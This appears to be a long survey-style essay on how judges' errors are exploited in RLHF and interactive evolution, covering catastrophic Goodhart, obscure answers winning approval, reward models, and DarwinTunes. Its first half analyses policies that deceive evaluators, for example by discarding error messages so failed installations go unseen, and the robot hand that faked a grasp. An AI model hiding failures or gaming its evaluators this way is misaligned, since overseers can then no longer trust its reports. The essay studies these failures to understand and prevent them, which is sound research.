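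If the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, the policy can exploit ever rarer and larger errors, keeping its divergence from the original policy arbitrarily small while its average score rises without limit. If quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to the original cannot be much better than it. This part of the argument does not require independence. The name "catastrophic Goodhart" is slightly misleading, because the resulting policy is no better than the original but not necessarily harmful.

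The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely raise both the reward and the divergence. The problem also cannot arise if the score is bounded. A person who rates answers from one to seven cannot be wrong by 1,000 points, though a reward model trained on her choices may have no such limit. Capping the reward has a drawback where the real stakes are heavy-tailed, because a stock-trading program with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for a huge loss as for an even larger one.

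Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models to see whether real rewards have heavy tails. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, and one, for random text, was ambiguous. They also searched for strings that one of the models overrated. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points of reward, at a KL divergence of about 13.

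Light tails are not enough, however, if the errors depend on quality. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The judge makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on candidates within one point of the average, and no errors on the rest. Her errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the expected quality of the candidates that clear the bar falls back to zero as the bar rises. The mediocre candidates are the confusing ones here, since only they can be badly overrated. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence of this kind explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall under strong optimisation, even though reward models seem to have light tails.

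A heavy tail of errors can also stay hidden until the number of candidates is large. Gui and colleagues show that best-of-n sampling depends mostly on the top 1/n of the scores, so a test with 100 candidates gives almost no information about errors that occur once in 10,000. In one of their simulations, the errors had a tail only slightly heavier than a normal distribution's, and quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually return to the average. With real answers scored by learned reward models, they rarely found quality falling as n grew, and then only in code generation.

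## When does it pay to be hard to judge?

A confusing candidate can win a large contest through one lucky rating. It can also beat a clear candidate on average if the clear one is visibly wrong. Suppose a judge compares two programs and cannot follow one of them. She can't tell whether it works, so she picks it about half the time. She would pick a working program she could follow more often than that, and an obviously broken one less often. A policy therefore gains by writing clearly if it can write working programs, and by writing programs nobody can follow if it can't.

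The effect of a judge's uncertainty depends on which answers she can give. Christiano and colleagues let their contractors answer "tie", which counted as half a vote for each clip, or "can't tell", which removed the comparison from the data. Either answer kept a bad but confusing clip from losing. The researchers partly dealt with this in their instructions for one task, balancing a pendulum. They warned contractors that the pendulum would often be off the side of the screen, and told them to prefer an upright pendulum they could see to one they couldn't. They gave no rule for comparing a fallen pendulum with one that was out of view.

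Confusing the judges can also simply slow learning. In the Atari game Qbert, a policy trained on choices computed from the game's score eventually did almost as well as one trained on the score itself, but a policy trained on people's choices never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the short clips people compared were hard to follow.

### A simple model of obscurity

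The numbers in this model are invented, and it serves only as an illustration. A policy can do a task clearly or obscurely. Its clear work is right with probability c. Judges accept clear work 95% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. They accept obscure work half the time either way. The approval rate for clear work is then

0.95 × c + 0.2 × (1 − c) = 0.2 + 0.75 × c,

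which is below 0.5 when c is below 0.4. Obscurity pays only on tasks that the policy would get right less than 40% of the time, so the model predicts exploitation mainly on tasks the policy cannot do. (This is one reason for the dispute over whether the policy in one of Wen and colleagues' experiments could see the passages it needed.)

A policy that is good overall can still win more approval by being obscure on the tasks it does worst. Suppose it is right 95% of the time on two thirds of its tasks and 20% of the time on the rest, or 70% overall. If all its work is clear, judges approve 72.5% of it. If its work on the hard third becomes obscure but is right just as often, approval rises to 77.5% and the false positive rate rises from 20% to 47%.

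More generally, let a be the acceptance rate for clear, correct work, f the rate for clear, incorrect work, and g the rate for obscure work. Obscure work is accepted more often than clear work when c is below (g − f)/(a − f).

| Judges | a | f | g | Obscurity pays when c is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Distrust obscure work | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
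| Are impressed by obscure work | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Catch more visible errors | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Miss more visible errors | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

When judges get better at catching visible errors, obscurity becomes an advantage on more tasks, because clear but wrong work does worse while obscure work does as well as before. A company that gives its reviewers better tests for readable programs should therefore also decide how they handle unreadable ones. Scoring "cannot tell" as a rejection would set g to zero, so obscurity would never be an advantage, but this rule has drawbacks of its own.

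In a pairwise comparison, the threshold depends on how often the rival is right. Suppose a clear right answer beats a clear wrong one 95% of the time, two clear answers of equal quality split the votes, and an obscure answer wins half the time against any rival. If a clear rival is right with probability w, a clear answer that is right with probability c wins with probability 0.5 + 0.45 × (c − w). The policy therefore wins more often with an obscure answer whenever it is less likely than its rival to be right, even if both are usually right.

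The model ignores the extra effort that obscure work may take, and the possibility that judges will learn that such work is usually wrong and stop approving it half the time. The threshold also describes only what judges would reward, and a policy has to produce obscure work before training can reinforce it. Most importantly, the model assumes that the policy chooses whether to be obscure before it is known whether the work is right. If a policy can obscure only its failures, its approval rate is 0.95 × c + 0.5 × (1 − c), which is higher than the rate for clear work at every c below 1.

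### Judges who see only part of what happened

A policy that acts on a computer can often hide its failures in this way, because people judge it by a log or a summary. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does in such cases. In their model, each run of the policy passes through a sequence of states s. Its true quality is the return G(s), the sum of the rewards for those states. The judge sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file. Several runs can leave the same log, so she has a belief B(s′ | O(s)), the probability she gives to each run s′ that could lie behind it. She values the log at the average return under that belief:

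G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all runs s′.

When she compares two logs that differ in value by d, she picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where β measures how consistent her choices are.

Ordinary RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything. If a given run always produces the same log, and she makes unlimited comparisons, the learned reward matches G_obs up to a constant. Training then favours the policy with the highest average G_obs, the one that looks best to her. Because the learned reward matches her judgement, every failure in this model comes from the gap between her judgement and true quality.

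Lang and colleagues define two such failures by comparison with a reference policy, and neither requires the policy to intend anything. A policy's *overestimation error* is the average amount by which the judge overrates its runs, counting runs she doesn't overrate as zero. Its *underestimation error* is the corresponding average for runs she underrates. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better to her than the reference does and has a higher overestimation error. It shows *overjustification* if it is truly worse than the reference and has a lower underestimation error.

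They prove that if RLHF prefers a suboptimal policy and does not also prefer the best one, the preferred policy shows at least one of these failures relative to the best policy. The judge's average valuation of a policy, minus its true value, equals its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. The judge rates the preferred policy higher than the best one, although its true value is lower, so this difference is larger for the preferred policy. That policy must therefore have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both.

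### Hiding a failed installation

In one example of deceptive inflation, a policy must install graphics card drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on the card. Installing the drivers gives a reward of 1 and installing CUDA gives 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA gives −5. The policy can add an instruction that discards error messages. A failed attempt then leaves the same log as no attempt, but its reward is −6 because the judge dislikes hidden failures.

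Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. When the log mentions only the drivers, the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the policy is hiding a failure, so she values that log at 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2.

| What the policy does | True value | Value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and discards any error | 3 | 4.5 |

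RLHF selects the policy that discards errors. If p is the probability the judge assigns to a hidden failure and r is the extra cost of a hidden failure, hiding looks better when p × (5 + r) is less than 5. Here, p would have to exceed 83% for honest logging to look better. The chance of a successful installation does not affect this condition, because the instruction hides only failures and successes still appear in the log.

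Making the judge more suspicious doesn't always help. Suppose CUDA installs only 10% of the time, so that the best policy stops after the drivers. A judge with 90% suspicion values the log from that policy at −4.4. She values trying CUDA and logging the error at −2.5, which is its true value, so RLHF selects the attempt. This is overjustification. The policy makes an attempt that will probably fail, because a logged error looks better to the judge than no mention of CUDA. Lang and colleagues show that when the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads ordinary RLHF to the best policy.

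### Paying to be seen

Overjustification is a failure even though it leaves the judge better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step.

In their main example, a policy installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installer logs only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. The policy can request a detailed log, which proves the success but which the judge would rather not read. Counting from the point where Python is installed, NumPy adds 5 to the reward, a failed attempt subtracts 1, and a detailed log of a success subtracts 1. Suppose again that half of all attempts succeed, and that when no errors are logged, the judge gives only a 10% chance that NumPy was installed.

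| What the policy does | True value | Value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after Python | 0 | 0.5 |
| Installs NumPy with the default log | 2 | −0.25 |
| Installs NumPy with a detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 |

RLHF selects the detailed log. If the judge's trust in silence rises above 30%, RLHF selects the policy that stops after Python and gets credit for an installation it never tried. No level of trust makes the default installation win, because stopping leaves the same silent log with no risk of a visible error. (At 90% trust, stopping meets both formal definitions, so "overjustification" can cover a policy that justifies nothing.)

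Lang and colleagues also trained reward models on the calculated choices of a simulated judge. The policies changed at the predicted thresholds, except in four settings of the NumPy example. This confirms the algebra, but no people took part, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen in practice.

### Can training recover the true reward?

In these examples, ordinary RLHF wrongly assumes that the judge saw everything. A system given her beliefs could take them into account when interpreting her choices, and in the NumPy example it could recover the full true reward. It could infer that stopping after Python is worth 0 from other runs whose logs have only one explanation. The judge values the silent log at 0.5 and believes there is a 10% chance that it means success. Since stopping is worth 0, a success must be worth 0.5/0.1 = 5, which is correct.

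The CUDA example has no such solution. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the policy discards error messages, so the judge's choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. If she thinks they are equally likely, the true rewards of 10 and 10 lead to the same choices as rewards of 110 for success with messages discarded and −90 for success without. More comparisons from the same judge cannot rule out the second pair, and a policy trained on it would discard the messages.

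A change to the rewards of individual states leaves the judge's choices the same if the resulting change in return averages to zero under her belief for every possible log. The system can recover the true return, up to a constant, only if no nonzero change in return meets this condition. Lang and colleagues call the set of these undetectable changes the *ambiguity*. Random noise in what the judge sees need not create any ambiguity. Her choices still determine the return if the noisy version of the states she sees carries all the information about them, she reasons by Bayes' rule, and she rules out no possible run.

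Lang and colleagues ran a small test in four settings with a simulated judge. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given the judge's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because their theory left an ambiguity in that setting.

### If the beliefs are wrong

The main objection is that all this requires an accurate model of what the judge believes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, argue that belief models which somebody has to specify by hand do not carry over to open-ended tasks. This is a serious problem for the remedy but not for the diagnosis. The proof that RLHF produces inflation or overjustification works for any beliefs, accurate or not, and nobody needs to know what they are. (It does assume a single judge, unlimited comparisons and choices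 that follow the formula.)

Lang and colleagues prove that, where there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. The size of these errors depends on the case. In the NumPy example, if the judge's trust in silence is 10% but the designers assume 12%, they infer that a success is worth 4.2 instead of 5. If they assume 20%, they infer 2.5. An error of two percentage points would hardly matter if the judge's trust were 90%. The proof does not cover cases where an ambiguity remains, such as the CUDA example.

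They also concede that people do not hold probabilities over whole histories of a complex system. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these with beliefs about features, such as whether a proof is correct. The judge's score is then the sum of the features she believes are present, each weighted by how much she likes it. The designers need a model flexible enough to represent every combination of true values and feedback that her own beliefs allow, but they don't need her exact list of features. Her feedback must also leave no ambiguity within that model. As a preliminary proposal, Lang and Forré suggest building one from a large pretrained model. Their approach weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to establish that the model is flexible enough.

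*RLHS* (2025) raises a separate limitation. The analysis stops when the interaction ends, so it does not cover what happens to a user who later acts on a false impression.

### The robot hand

The robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball is a real case of a judge with a partial view. OpenAI reported it in a post, and the paper by Christiano and colleagues does not mention it. In Lang and colleagues' terms, a hand around the ball and a hand between the ball and the camera are different states that produce the same image.

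The judges believed they were seeing a real grasp and were not confused, which makes this case worse than obscurity. If judges accept a fake grasp as often as a real one, g equals a in the obscurity model, and the threshold rises from 0.4 to 1. Faking then benefits any policy that sometimes fails, however skilled it is.

The designers' white lines made the two states look different, so nobody had to model the judges' beliefs. Lang and Forré describe another possible response, which leaves the image unchanged. If the designers know the judges believed the hand was holding the ball, they can treat the approval as a reward for grasping, as the judges intended.

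Adding the lines was the simpler solution here. OpenAI does not report how often the trick occurred before or after the change. Someone also had to notice the trick first, which is easier when watching one hand and one ball than when reading a log of several thousand lines.

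## What has interactive evolution shown about people as selectors?

Interactive evolution is a good place to see how well people do as selectors, because their choices usually drive the search directly, with no learned reward in between. Pei and Takagi (2018), in *Research Progress Survey on Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, counted 1,267 papers up to 2017. Most of these papers concern applications or ways to reduce user fatigue, and few investigate exploitation of human error. But we can learn a lot from them about random errors, and about failures that look like the judge's fault but aren't.

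### One generation, step by step

*Deep Interactive Evolution* keeps the pick-and-mutate cycle of Biomorphs, Dawkins's 1986 program, but adds a neural network called the generator. Researchers first train the generator on photographs of one kind of thing, such as shoes or faces.

1. The program draws 20 lists of 20 random numbers, and the generator turns each list into a picture.
2. The user ticks the pictures that have something worth keeping, and sets a slider for the amount of random change.
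3. The program breeds new lists from pairs of ticked pictures. For each of the 20 numbers, a coin toss decides which parent's value the child gets.
4. Each ticked picture and each child has a 50% chance of mutation, which adds random noise to all its numbers.
5. The program adds two entirely new lists and shows the next 20 pictures.

A user who ticks three pictures therefore gets those three back (possibly mutated), along with 15 children and two newcomers.

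Users may tick a picture they don't like. Someone trying to evolve a particular face, for example, may tick a bad likeness because the hair is right, hoping the hair will turn up later on a better face. The program treats this tick like any other, so people can use it to plan ahead, but nobody can read the recorded ticks as ratings.

Sixteen volunteers used the system to recreate a shoe and then a face, spending at least ten generations on each. Many got close to the shoe within a few generations, but the volunteers usually captured only a few characteristics of the face. The last picture was not always the volunteer's favourite, partly because the random changes sometimes destroyed the best one.

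### Searching in two spaces

In a 1998 overview, Takagi describes interactive evolution as a search in two spaces at once. In *parameter space*, each candidate is a point whose coordinates are the numbers that produce it, such as a hearing aid's amplification at various frequencies. In *psychological space*, the coordinates are impressions, such as how harsh or clear the result sounds. The user has a goal in psychological space and rates each candidate by how close its impression comes to that goal. The program has no access to psychological space, so it uses the ratings to choose which points in parameter space to try next.

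This picture helps separate several kinds of error. If a person's ratings fluctuate, either the goal or the measure of distance from it shifts. Takagi notes in the Japanese survey that some fluctuation is unavoidable even when people judge without contradiction and keep the same standards. A steady bias puts the goal away from where the person would put it on reflection. And if the user can't perceive some difference between candidates, the program can move a long way in parameter space without changing the user's impression.

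### Does the wobble matter?

According to Takagi, fluctuation in people's ratings matters very little. Researchers measured how much the ratings fluctuate, added that fluctuation to simulated searches, and found no practical effect on how well the searches converged. He explains that the target is a region of acceptable results, and a small shift in the goal leaves most of that region unchanged. Somebody who wants ideas for next year's car doesn't even need the search to converge on one design, since several different cars with the right character are more useful than one.

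I find this convincing for random errors, but it doesn't address consistent ones. A simulation that adds random fluctuation to a person's usual ratings treats those ratings as correct. If they are biased, the simulated search can move straight to the biased goal and still count as a success.

Short runs also hide a bias. Suppose a bias has shifted the goal the user has in mind 3 units to one side of the true goal. A search starts 10 units from the true goal and moves half a unit per generation towards the user's goal. The invented figures below give the remaining distance to the true goal.

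| Generation | Unbiased user | Biased user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 40 | 0 | 3.0 |

At generation 10, hardly anyone would notice the difference. By generation 20 the biased search has roughly reached its best result, and after that it gets slightly worse while the user's ratings still improve a little. Most interactive searches stop at about this point because the user is tired.

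The damage in this example is limited because the user has a definite goal, even if it is misplaced. If the user prefers more of something, such as crispness in a picture, the search has no natural stopping point, and a longer run does more harm.

### When people change their minds

Users' criteria can also change during a search. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, Woolley and Stanley (2013) expect this and count it as a strength. Their main example is Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures from sets of 15 and publish the ones they like, which others can then breed further. One line of pictures led to a convincing skull after 74 generations, or at least four sessions at 10 to 20 generations each.

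When Woolley and Stanley made the skull the explicit target of an automatic search with the same algorithm, all 20 attempts failed to find it, though each ran for 30,000 generations. They argue that the program rewarded resemblance to the skull, so it discarded the pictures that led there, which did not look like a skull and which people had kept for other reasons.

The comparison is a little unfair to the program. As far as Woolley and Stanley report, nobody on Picbreeder was trying to make that skull, whereas the program had to reproduce that particular picture. If the users had produced a convincing teapot instead, the researchers could have made the same comparison with the teapot. A fairer test would give people the skull as a target too. Volunteers struggled to recreate a chosen face, which suggests that people would find this hard.

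Woolley and Stanley's own experiment has a cleaner measure of success, which is whether a simulated robot gets out of a maze. The mazes were full of dead ends, where a program that rewards getting closer to the exit tends to get stuck. People picked promising behaviours and could ask the program for descendants that behaved in new ways. This combination solved the mazes three to four times faster than a search for novelty alone, and eight to ten times faster in elapsed time, even counting the time people spent choosing. A user who overrated a behaviour could waste time, but the robot still had to get out for the search to count as a success.

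A picture search has no objective test of success. If a user sets out to breed a butterfly and ends up delighted with a skull, the record of choices is the same whether the user found something better or got distracted.

### What it costs to spare the user

Fatigue limits how long a search can run and how many candidates each generation can have. A screen can show perhaps 20 pictures at once, but people can compare fewer melodies because they must hear them one after another and remember them. Researchers have tried many ways to reduce the work, and each introduces its own errors.

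| Remedy | What the user does | Error it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse ratings | Gives one of a few grades, or just a tick | Hides differences within a grade |
| Paired comparisons | Picks the better of two | Leaves most pairs uncompared |
| Eye tracking | Looks at the candidates | Rewards whatever draws the eye |
| Predicted ratings | Rates the early generations | Adds the model's own mistakes |
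| Borrowed models | Rates a few candidates | Brings in other people's tastes |

**Coarse ratings.** Takagi reports that in tests, users found a scale with only a few grades significantly less tiring. Such a scale also gives unequal candidates the same grade, which acts as a kind of noise. Pei and Takagi add that grades should be relative to the current generation. On a fixed scale, nearly every candidate in late generations would earn a high grade, and the program would have little basis for choosing between them.

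When grades are relative, a "five" in generation 15 only means that the candidate was among the best on the screen, so the average grade stays much the same throughout a run. Approval that rises faster than quality, one of the two signs of exploitation, therefore can't show up in the run's ordinary record.

**Paired comparisons.** Choosing between two candidates is easier than grading 16, especially with sounds or films. A knockout tournament among 16 takes 15 comparisons, whereas a complete ranking takes at least 45, so the tournament leaves much of the order unknown. For example, a good candidate that loses to the champion in the first round gets the same result as the worst candidate.

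In *Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution*, Takagi and Pallez (2009) proposed a method that uses paired comparisons more efficiently. For each candidate, called the parent, *differential evolution* makes a child by adding the difference between two other candidates to a third and mixing the result with the parent. The user compares the child with its parent, and the better one survives. Takagi and Pallez tested the method on simulated users, whose preferences followed a formula with four overlapping peaks and whose ratings came in five grades. With 16 candidates, it became significantly better than the other methods tested after about 10 generations on a task with three parameters, but only after about 40 on tasks with five or more.

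Takagi and Pallez say a practical run lasts 10 to 20 generations, or 30 at most. On the harder tasks, a real user would therefore have given up before the advantage appeared, though the comparisons would still have been easier to make. The simulated users also had no moods and no biases apart from the coarseness of their grades. Researchers in this field rely on simulated users to compare algorithms under identical conditions, but such users can't reveal a weakness that only people have.

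**Eye tracking.** Pallez, Collard and colleagues (2007), in *Eye-Tracking Evolutionary Algorithm to minimize user fatigue in IEC*, suggested replacing almost all ratings with eye tracking. Their program would assume that the longer and more often a person looks at a candidate, the better it is. They left the centre of the screen empty because eyes drift there whatever is shown. A larger problem is that people also stare at things that are strange or hard to make out, so a search that rewards staring would produce more of them, even if the user liked none of them.

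**Predicted ratings.** The most far-reaching remedy is a model that learns to predict the user's ratings and does some of the rating. Takagi lists 16 papers on this up to 2000, well before RLHF. The simplest models rated a new candidate by its distance from candidates the user had already rated, which works badly when some parameters matter much more than others. A neural network can learn which parameters matter, but it needs more data than a tired user can supply. Ten generations of 20 candidates yield only 200 ratings.

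Early models were often used for modest tasks, such as sorting the candidates on the screen by predicted rating to make comparison easier, though users may then simply follow the order. Pei and Takagi describe a more ambitious use, in which the trained model replaces the person in later generations and searches far more candidates than a person could look at. This model is an early version of the idea behind the reward model in RLHF, and it introduces the same second gap, between human judgement and the learned score. Here a very small set of ratings would have to guide a much more intensive search. Pei and Takagi list the difference between the user and the model, and how to reduce it, among the open questions.

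Researchers have also used earlier users' models so that a new user's search has a model from the start. The program compares the predictions of several of these models with the new user's ratings, then uses the best-fitting one to propose candidates until the new user's own model is ready. Someone with unusual tastes will therefore spend the first part of the search seeing candidates chosen to suit someone else.

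Another compromise is to let the computer search using an ordinary formula and consult a person only occasionally. In one project Takagi describes, a program evolved rules for classifying eight types of flaw in stainless steel, and a person evaluated the results every 100 generations. The rules changed a lot at generations 100 and 200, evidently because the person wanted something the formula had not been rewarding.

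### DarwinTunes

The largest experiment of this kind solved the fatigue problem by sharing the work among thousands of people. In *Evolution of Music by Public Choice*, MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012) set up a website, DarwinTunes, where the public bred short pieces of music.

The pieces were eight-second loops, with four bars of four beats, that a program built from plain electronic tones. The researchers avoided real instruments because listeners might react to the instrument instead of the music. New Atlas reports that the population descended from two random founders and bred for 100 generations before anyone listened.

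After that, the program kept a population of 100 loops. Visitors heard them in batches and rated them from "I can't stand it" to "I love it". Once 20 loops had ratings, the top ten became parents. The program paired them, mixed their musical material and added random mutations to produce 20 new loops. These replaced the ten parents and the other ten rated loops, so a fifth of the population changed each generation.

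According to Inside Science's *Evolution Produces Tasteful Tunes* (2012), 6,931 listeners gave 85,533 ratings to 50,480 loops over 2,513 generations. On average, a listener rated about 12 loops, too few to be tiring, and a loop received fewer than two ratings before the program kept or eliminated it. Selection was gentle, since half of the rated loops became parents. It was also noisy, because one listener's bad mood or dislike of dance music could eliminate a loop.

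To test whether the music had improved, the researchers had people rate loops from different generations side by side, since listeners and their expectations may have changed from week to week. Average appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations and then levelled off, according to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*. Chord clarity and rhythmic complexity, which a program could measure, rose and levelled off at about the same time. Both stayed low in control populations that bred without selection.

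The first 600 generations are the best evidence I know of that random error does little harm even in a long search. They lasted far longer than one person could sit through, and the real listeners who judged them disagreed with one another and gave each loop very few ratings. Takagi's reassurance holds up well here, within its limited scope.

### Why the music stopped improving

One might guess that the plateau came from the listeners. Perhaps all the loops had become equally pleasant to them, so that their ratings no longer favoured anything in particular. To find out, MacCallum and colleagues used the *Price equation*, a formula that divides evolutionary change into two parts. If z is a trait, such as a loop's appeal, and w is the number of offspring a loop has, then

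change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄,

where w̄ is the average number of offspring and Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average of its offspring. The first term is positive if the better loops have more offspring. The second is negative if offspring tend to be worse than their parents. When every parent has the same number of offspring and everyone else has none, the equation becomes simple arithmetic:

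change = (parents' average − everyone's average) + (offspring's average − parents' average).

These invented figures show why the distinction is useful.

| | All rated loops | Parents | Offspring | Selection | Transmission | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early progress | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Stalled by poor transmission | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.2 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Stalled by indifferent judges | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

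Average appeal is flat in both of the last two cases, but in the first of these the listeners are choosing as well as ever and the program is ruining what they choose.

MacCallum and colleagues found that the plateau was due mainly to a fall in the fidelity of transmission, meaning that offspring resembled their parents less than before. They also estimated which combination of chord clarity and rhythmic complexity would please listeners most, and the loops had not reached it.

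Fidelity became a problem only later, probably because a random change can hardly make a meaningless string of tones worse, but most random changes will spoil a good tune. Mixing two parent tunes may do even more damage. According to a summary of his commentary by BEACON, an evolution research centre, the biologist Chris Adami thought it likely that mixing broke up chords and rhythms that had worked well together. Armand Leroi, one of the experimenters, told Scientific American that he wanted to adjust the rates of mutation and mixing to see whether the music would improve again.

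Comparing offspring with the ratings that got their parents selected can make transmission look poor even when the program copied everything faithfully. Some of those parents will have been rated highly by luck, which won't carry over to the next generation. With fewer than two ratings per loop, the effect could be large. Measures such as chord clarity are safer because a program computes them from the sound, so they don't depend on a listener's mood.

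Another criticism of the experiment is that it tells us less about real musical culture than it seems to. Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012), in *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, pointed out that DarwinTunes changed the loops rarely and at random, so only the listeners' choices could give the process a direction. By contrast, people who pass on a song or a word constantly alter it in ways that suit their own minds. In experiments where people learned an invented language from one another, the language acquired some of the basic properties of real ones even though nobody selected anything. Similarly, *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* points out that when songs become simpler and easier to remember over the generations, this may be because singers simplify them while learning them, rather than because listeners select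 the simpler ones.

A steady drift in what a system produces is weak evidence about the judges unless one knows what the system would have done without them. In *Deep Interactive Evolution*, pictures showed more visual faults the longer people evolved them. The mutation step is a more likely cause than users overlooking the faults or liking them. The generator learned to make pictures from random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. With the slider at half its maximum, ten generations of mutation would raise this to 1.5 on average, even if the user ticked pictures at random, and the generator had no training on numbers spread so widely.

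DarwinTunes had a good control for this, in the populations that bred without listeners. Most interactive systems have none.

### Why reports of exploitation are rare

Part of the reason is weak selection pressure, since even a patient user looks at only a few hundred candidates. In one recent biology experiment, *A digital DNA system favours the superiority of unidirectional inheritance*, 13 volunteers chose among five recordings in each of four rounds, or 20 in total. Candidates that appeal to people for the wrong reasons may not turn up in so small a sample unless they are common.

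Researchers also seldom have an independent standard for judging people's choices. DarwinTunes tested whether people liked the later loops more, and they did. Leroi suspected that the site had attracted fans of electronic dance music, which would explain why the loops came to sound like it. If so, the music reflects the taste of an unrepresentative audience rather than listeners' mistakes about what they enjoyed.

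Researchers sometimes check a user's choices by asking other people. Takagi reports a project in which a user evolved a filter to repair distorted speech, and other listeners agreed that the result sounded better. Their agreement rules out a peculiarity of one user's hearing, but listeners could all make the same mistake, such as taking a bright sound for a clear one. Asking them to write down the words they heard would have been a stricter test of clarity.

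### Measuring it with a known answer

The simplest interactive task with a known answer is Interactive One-Max. In the original One-Max problem, a program has to turn a string of zeros and ones into all ones. Pallez and colleagues used a version, due to Cheng and Kosorukoff, that shows each string as a colour. The string has 24 digits, eight each for red, green and blue, and all ones gives pure white. The user picks bright colours, and the task would suit a study of exploitation because the experimenter can calculate exactly how good each choice was. Pallez and colleagues tried it with eight colours on the screen and a mouse in place of the eye tracker. The colours got brighter over the first nine generations, but the paper reports no firm quantitative results. Pallez and colleagues were testing the eye-tracking method, so they did not look for exploitation.

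It would, for example, show what happens when the judge can't see a difference. Within each colour, the first four digits contribute up to 240 units of brightness and the last four only 15. Someone who gets all the leading digits right has a colour that looks almost white, with 12 of the 24 digits still left to chance. About half of those will be ones, so the search would stall at around 18. Brightness and the number of ones are accordingly only moderately related, with a correlation of about 0.59 in strength in the samples Pallez and colleagues drew. (For independent random digits, the theoretical value is 0.61.)

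The task would also reveal a consistent bias. Suppose that true quality is the sum of the red, green and blue values, so that magenta (full red and full blue) scores 510 and pure green scores 255. By the usual formula for screens, the green is about two and a half times as bright to the human eye, so a user who wants the brighter colour will probably pick the worse one. An experimenter could count such mistakes in every generation and check whether they become more common as the search continues. Running the same search with a program that always picks the highest true score would show how much of any stall was due to the search itself.

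One-Max is a limited test of lasting harm because white has the highest true score and also looks brightest. The bias towards green would therefore make the search take longer to reach white, but would not stop it from getting there.

Researchers have used interactive evolution to help witnesses build a picture of a suspect, because people often remember a face as a whole and can't describe its individual features. These police composites have a correct answer, the suspect's actual face, but the witness judges them from memory, which may be wrong in ways the witness can't detect. The volunteers in *Deep Interactive Evolution* had a target picture to compare with. If experimenters showed volunteers the target only once, before they started, they could measure in each generation whether the evolved face was becoming more like the target or only more like what the volunteer remembered.

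## How does a reward model learn from choices, and what happens when it is pushed hard?

A reward model can score answers indefinitely, whereas a user gets tired. Its scores come from a simple formula fitted to people's choices, and that formula largely determines what happens when the choices are inconsistent or wrong.

### From choices to scores

Developers usually start from a language model already trained on good example answers. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) calls this stage supervised fine-tuning. The model can now write fluent answers, but it has not been trained on which of two such answers people prefer. RLHF adds this training by having the model write pairs of answers for judges to compare. A reward model learns from the judges' choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model,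 now called the policy, on the reward model's scores.

The reward model needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, then

P(judge picks the first) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Equal scores give a 50% chance that people pick the first answer. If the first answer's score is higher by 1, the chance is 73%; a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. If people pick the first answer with probability p, the gap must be log(p/(1 − p)). The predictions depend only on gaps, so adding ten to every score would change none of them, and a score of 7 means nothing by itself.

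Training looks for the scores that make the judges' actual choices most probable. For each comparison, the network pays a loss of

log(1 + e^(−(r_w − r_l))),

where r_w is the score of the answer the judge picked and r_l the score of the other. If the winner is already 3 ahead, the loss is only 0.05. If the scores are equal it is 0.69, and if the winner is 3 behind it is 3.05. The scores change most where the prediction was most wrong, so a careless slip on an easy pair pulls harder on them than a slip on a close one.

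### The penalty for moving away

The reward model has learned from answers that the starting policy wrote, and its scores are less reliable for answers unlike those. So training includes a penalty for moving away from the start, and the policy maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence.

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers the policy now gives, where π(y) is the policy's current probability of giving answer y and π₀(y) is its probability at the start. Suppose the starting policy gave two answers equally often and the trained one gives the first 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). A policy that always gives an answer it used to give once in a million times has a divergence of 13.8 nats.

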